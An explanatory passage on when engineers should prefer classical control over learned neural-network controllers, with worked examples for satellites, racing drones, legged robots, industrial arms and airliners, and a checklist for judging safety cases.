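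InnoCube's operators introduced the limit of 20° per second on its rotation only after launch, so Djebko and colleagues had to train the existing network further. With the classical law in the earlier satellite example, an engineer could halve the peak turning rate by dividing k by four and d by two. The turn would take twice as long, but the stability proof would still hold because it covers all positive values of k and d.

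Training time is no longer the main difficulty in making such a change. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that optimised software can train some drone controllers within seconds. But it adds that most learned drone controllers stay fixed once in use, which limits how well they adapt to changing conditions. If developers do retrain one, they need to test its behaviour again because its weights have changed.

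### Combining the two

Many systems don't choose between a network and a classical controller. One option is to let a network add a small correction to a classical law:

u = −kθ − dω + c·tanh(z),

where z is the network's output and c is the largest correction allowed. With the satellite's original values of k = 0.4 and d = 4, and with c = 0.01 N m, the correction can never hold the satellite more than c/k = 0.025 radians, or about 1.4°, from its target once the initial error has died away. This is true whatever the network outputs, as long as there is no significant delay and the motor doesn't saturate. The price is that the network can't do much more than fine-tune the motion.

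The second F-15 system was a correction of this general kind. Djebko and colleagues mention a later project, HOPAS, that aimed to have a network modify the PID commands of a European satellite, but its fully AI-controlled loop ran only in simulation and on the ground. For legged robots, *Residual MPC* (2025) and *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2025) both combine reinforcement learning with MPC, the latter for walking on two legs.

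Another option is to put a learned model inside MPC. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a controller that learns a model of the disturbances while the robot walks and uses it to choose the next commands. When the 40 kg humanoid in the earlier example picks up a 5 kg box, such a model could learn the extra downward force of 49 N, and MPC would then plan enough force to support it. The limits on force and friction stay in the optimisation, so engineers can still change them without retraining. However, the robot respects limits on its future state only if the learned model predicts that state accurately enough.

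A network can also set high-level commands while a classical loop carries them out. Swift's network output the total thrust and turning rates, the same commands a human pilot gives, and a conventional inner loop converted them into motor speeds. Astrobee's network output a force and a torque, and the robot's existing software calculated how to produce them with the fans. This division simplifies the network's task and lets engineers test the inner loop separately.

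Bahnam and colleagues removed the inner loop and let their network command the motors directly. They argue that a conventional inner loop becomes unpredictable when the motors are close to their limits, as a racing drone's motors are much of the time. Their result suggests that the inner loop can slow a drone somewhat, but a delivery drone rarely needs to fly that close to its limits.

### A success rate is not a guarantee

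In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid using the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is a good result for a general-purpose robot in a real factory, but at that rate a robot making one attempt a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

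Whether that is acceptable depends on how the robot fails. Someone can pick up a part dropped into the wrong box, but if the robot swings an arm into a worker, even one such failure in a million attempts may be too many. The 96% figure doesn't distinguish between these failures, because it measures how often the robot finished its task.

Engineers can make failures safer without making them rarer, and vice versa. An independent safety system that stops the arm near people could keep the 4% of failures harmless. Better training could raise the success rate to 99.9%, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about the remaining 0.1%.

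## When should classical control be preferred?

Engineers should prefer classical control when a failure would be costly, they have a good model of the plant, and a classical law already performs well enough. A network would then complicate the safety argument and gain little. For other cases, this order of questions avoids wasted work:

1. Name the constraint and the harm that would follow if the plant broke it.
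2. Ask whether the plant model is good enough for a proof about that constraint.
3. Ask whether a classical law already meets the performance target.
4. If it doesn't, ask whether a safety layer can hold the network to hard limits, whether a verifier can prove that the trained network respects them, or whether a monitor can switch to a trusted backup in time.
5. If none of these works and a failure would be severe, don't give the network authority over the plant. If a failure would be mild, measure how often it happens and decide on that basis.

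### Is the model good enough?

The model only has to include what affects the constraint. To prove that a mobile robot stops in time, engineers need to know its weakest braking and longest delay, but they don't need a detailed model of its tyres. Extra detail doesn't always improve performance either. *Reticulating Splines* (Recht, 2026) mentions a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model did as well as a more accurate one.

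Fitting a model to recordings is risky if a controller was running at the time. Suppose the next state is ax + bu, and the controller always sent u = −0.7x. The recordings show the state halving at every step, which fits a plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 and one with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 equally well. If engineers raise the gain from 0.7 to 2.5, the second plant still settles, because each step multiplies the state by −0.4, but the first diverges, because each step multiplies it by −1.3. Recht points out that expensive robots always run with their low-level controllers on, so this problem is common. Adding test signals that don't depend on the state can distinguish the two plants.

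Classical methods may also fail when the model is very uncertain. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues) notes that current robust control can handle only small uncertainty, so engineers have to measure the plant thoroughly first. But a poor model isn't in itself a reason to use a network, because safety layers, verifiers and monitors also rely on models.

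### Is the classical law really too weak?

Engineers should tune a classical control law before replacing it, which can be quick. In a pole-balancing example from *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a search algorithm found a nearly optimal value for one gain after five 30-second trials.

A plant that changes over time doesn't necessarily need a network either. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) simulate a classical adaptive controller, which adjusts its own gains while it runs. The controller kept following its target after the plant's damping suddenly fell by a factor of 100.

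Some performance targets are out of reach for any controller. At each frequency, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by some factor S, and smaller values are better. Suppose a plant diverges as e^(pt) when left alone, and the control loop responds reliably only up to a frequency Ω. Stein uses a result called Bode's integral to show that the average of ln S up to Ω is then about πp/Ω, whatever the controller. The lowest value that S can have across the whole range is therefore

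e^(πp/Ω).

For a stick balanced on a hand, p = √(g/L), where L is the stick's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein puts the limit on a person's reaction speed at about 2 Hz, or 12.6 rad/s. A 1-metre stick then gives S ≈ 2.2, and a 10-centimetre stick gives S ≈ 12. With S at 12, an error of about 8% in the loop's response can make the stick fall. Faster sensors and motors would help, but a network with the same reaction speed would do no better, because the limit on S applies to every linear controller and a smooth network behaves almost linearly near the upright position.

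### Satellite pointing

For a satellite, the constraints are on pointing error and turning rate. Violating them can ruin the mission but is unlikely to hurt anyone. The rigid-body equations are accurate, and the proportional-derivative law provably settles for any inertia. Recht (2020), in *What We've Learned to Control*, notes that engineers have flown satellites since the mid-1960s by fitting a model and designing the controller as if the model were exact. Newer theory showed that this approach is about as good as possible for the standard linear problem.

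The best choice is therefore a classical control law tuned for the mission. InnoCube's network pointed the satellite more accurately than the default law did, but nobody had retuned that law.

A failed reaction wheel could change which type of controller is preferable. *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a satellite in which one wheel fails after 3,000 seconds. Under a proportional-derivative law with fixed gains, the satellite then swings far off target and keeps oscillating. If there is a spare wheel, software can detect the fault and share the torque among the remaining wheels, which is still classical control. With only two working wheels, the satellite can produce torque about only two axes, so it may need a sequence of turns to reach some orientations. A learned controller could be worth trying for that.

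### An airliner's inner control loop

Classical control is clearly the better choice for an aircraft's inner loop, which moves the control surfaces many times a second to hold attitude. If the loop fails badly, everyone on board may die. Manufacturers have good models from wind tunnels and flight tests, and classical laws already meet the handling requirements. A network would have to fail less often than any test could demonstrate, and European policy doesn't currently accept learned components at that level of criticality.

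The argument is even stronger for an aircraft that is unstable without control, as some fighters are. Stein calls the controllers of such plants "operationally critical". If a deviation grows as e^(3t), with t in seconds, a monitor that takes half a second to switch to the backup lets it grow 4.5-fold.

Damage to the aircraft could change the choice of controller, because the model of the aircraft would no longer be accurate. NASA's F-15 programme explored this case with a neural network that adjusted a classical controller's commands. Giving a network full authority would require either a proof that covers the whole flight envelope or an independent backup that can recover from anything the network does. A regulator would also have to accept that proof or backup.

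### An industrial arm near people

The constraint here is the contact force, and the harm is injury. Suppose the moving part of the arm has mass m and speed v, and it hits a hand that can't move away. If the hand acts like a spring of stiffness k, it absorbs all the kinetic energy, and the peak force is

F = v√(mk).

With m = 10 kg, k = 50,000 N/m and a force limit of 150 N, the arm may move at up to 0.21 m/s. A separate safety system can enforce this speed limit using only the joint measurements, without a model of the task.

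Beyond that, the choice depends on the job. Lutter and Peters say that engineers can build very precise models of rigid arms, and that these models remain valid outside the recorded data. Classical control is enough for a repeated weld, but often not for picking up objects of many shapes. In that case, a network can plan the motion while classical loops drive the joints and the certified safety system limits the speed.

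The load could change this choice. A 5 kg tool lowers the speed limit to 0.17 m/s. With a sharp tool, such as the knife mentioned earlier, the arm needs a fence instead.

### A legged robot on rubble

A legged robot crossing loose rubble must not fall, but nobody can model how the rubble will shift under its feet, so there is no useful proof that it will stay upright. Classical planning also struggles when feet land earlier or later than scheduled, whereas a trained network can react at once.

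If a fall can damage only the robot, a learned walking controller is the better choice. Jimenez Rodriguez notes that such controllers typically send target joint positions to a PID loop, so engineers can still clip those targets to hard limits. Operators should measure how often the robot falls on similar rubble.

If survivors might be lying beside the robot, a fall could kill someone. No safety layer, verifier or backup can currently guarantee balance on rubble, so the network shouldn't control the robot there. A tracked vehicle would be safer because it doesn't have to balance.

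MPC becomes a good option on a flat floor. Partial proofs may also extend the range of learned controllers. Jimenez Rodriguez reports that a hopping robot made over 3,000 hops across stairs, ramps and narrow bridges using a learned controller built around a stability condition. But those surfaces are far more predictable than rubble.

### A racing drone with nobody nearby

In a drone race, a team that crashes may lose a drone and perhaps the race, so it can rely on measured results. In Abu Dhabi, the winning team's time-trial network completed five of seven flights in 16 or 17 seconds, while its most reliable network completed 38 of 43 but took about 23 seconds. The fast network would win about 71% of races against a rival who always finishes in 19 seconds, and the reliable one would win none. If the rival always took 25 seconds, the reliable network would win about 88%. These estimates rest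 on few flights, but they show why the safest controller isn't always the best one for a race.

For drone racing, a learned controller is the better choice unless a well-tuned MPC scheme matches its lap times with fewer crashes. The presence of spectators would change that choice. If a drone flying level at 28 m/s and a height of 5 metres loses power, it travels about 28 metres before it hits the ground, ignoring drag. A cut-off system that takes half a second to act adds another 14 metres. Keeping people away is therefore also a constraint, and something other than the network has to enforce it.

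### Proofs first, or measured reliability?

Control engineers and robot-learning researchers disagree about how much proofs matter. In a debate at a May 2025 robotics conference about whether data will solve robotics, Leslie Kaelbling argued that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Jimenez Rodriguez distinguishes a Lyapunov proof, which shows that a particular controller will behave properly on a particular robot, from a statistical bound, which shows that a training procedure will probably produce a good controller. Vernade and colleagues add that control researchers put stability before optimality because many designs that are optimal in theory are too fragile to use.

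On the other side, Daniela Rus said that physics gives clean models for controlled environments, but that "those assumptions collapse" outside them. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. It adapted to differences in size and firmness, and it learned to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) writes that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". Recht thinks real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, a view that doesn't fit neatly on either side.

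A textbook example about a spinning satellite supports this warning. Let e₁ and e₂ be the fractional errors in the strength of its two actuators. For one simple controller, the loop is stable exactly when

2 + e₁ + e₂ > 0 and 1 + e₁ + e₂ + 101e₁e₂ > 0.

If only one actuator is wrong, the loop is stable for any error above −100%. But if one actuator is 10% too strong and the other is 10% too weak, the second expression is −0.01 and the loop is unstable. Randomly varying both errors by up to 15% in simulation would reveal the problem in about a tenth of the runs. A proof that covers both errors together would also find it, but a proof that considers one error at a time would miss it. Recht argues that if a problem like this appears in a simple linear system, engineers shouldn't just hope that it's absent from a complicated one.

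Simulation also has weaknesses. Recht says in *Reticulating Splines* that nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be, and that training often fits quirks of the simulator that the real world doesn't have. Simulators, like proofs, are subject to the control theorist Karl Åström's warning, quoted by Bitmead (2025) in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, that the "cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given".

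Which side of the dispute is right depends largely on how rare failures have to be. By the 3/n rule from earlier, a team needs about 30 flights without a crash to show that a drone crashes in fewer than one flight in ten, and 300 hours without a fall to show that a legged robot falls less than once in 100 hours. Both tests are feasible, although 300 hours on one pile of rubble may be a poor guide to performance on another. No practical amount of testing would be enough for the airliner, so its manufacturer can't replace a proof with measured reliability.

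The control engineers are therefore right about the airliner. They are also right about the satellite, where a proof takes almost no effort. The learning researchers have the better argument about the drone, and about the legged robot when nobody is near it, because a proof there would rest on a model that nobody trusts. For the industrial arm, each side is right about a different part, since the network's skill has to be measured but the speed limit can be proved. Tedrake also concluded that robotics will probably need both data and models.

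### What a reviewer should ask for

The table lists the evidence a reviewer should ask for. Its last column gives sample answers for a mobile robot with the same brakes as in the earlier example.

| Evidence | Question | An adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact property | What must never happen, or how rarely may it happen? | The robot never hits a stationary obstacle |
| Operating range | Where does the property hold? | At up to 2 m/s on dry, level floors |
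| Assumptions | What must be true of the model, sensors and timing? | Braking of at least 4 m/s², a delay of at most 0.1 s, and a distance error of at most 0.05 m |
| Proof or test | Does the argument cover the whole range? | The robot needs 0.7 m to stop, and the monitor predicts one step ahead and adds 0.05 m for sensor error |
| Backup | What takes over, and what could disable it? | Spring-loaded brakes that engage if the power or the computer fails |
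| Monitoring | How will operators notice that an assumption has stopped being true? | The robot logs its braking at every stop and goes out of service below 4.5 m/s² |

Monitoring can also catch problems that nobody listed in advance. A system approaching instability often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so slower recovery is a useful warning even without an accurate model.

Some signs suggest that a safety case is weak:

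- It offers an average for a worst-case requirement. If a satellite points 100° off target in one of 1,000 runs, that run adds only 0.1° to the average error.
- It uses "safe" or "certifiable" without stating the permitted failure rate. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026), the user chooses how likely a violation may be. If that probability is 0.001 per command and the robot receives 50 commands a second, the requirement allows an average of one violation every 20 seconds. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) found that methods without a plant model mostly give probabilistic bounds of this kind, while most model-based methods give strict guarantees.
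- It treats a few successes as proof of reliability. The University of Würzburg announced that the InnoCube team had shown that AI "can be reliably applied". Thirteen successful manoeuvres are too few to support that.
- It calls a simulator "high-fidelity" without comparing its predictions with new measurements from the real plant.
- It compares a carefully trained network with a classical law that nobody tuned, or reports only task performance. Schoellig and colleagues want benchmarks to cover robustness, safety and computing time as well.
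- It gives outsiders no way to check the results. Schoellig and colleagues found that only 38 of 182 papers from a series of conference sessions on learning-based control had released their code.
- It presents a classical proof that leaves out delay, actuator limits or sensor faults. A familiar equation doesn't excuse a missing assumption.
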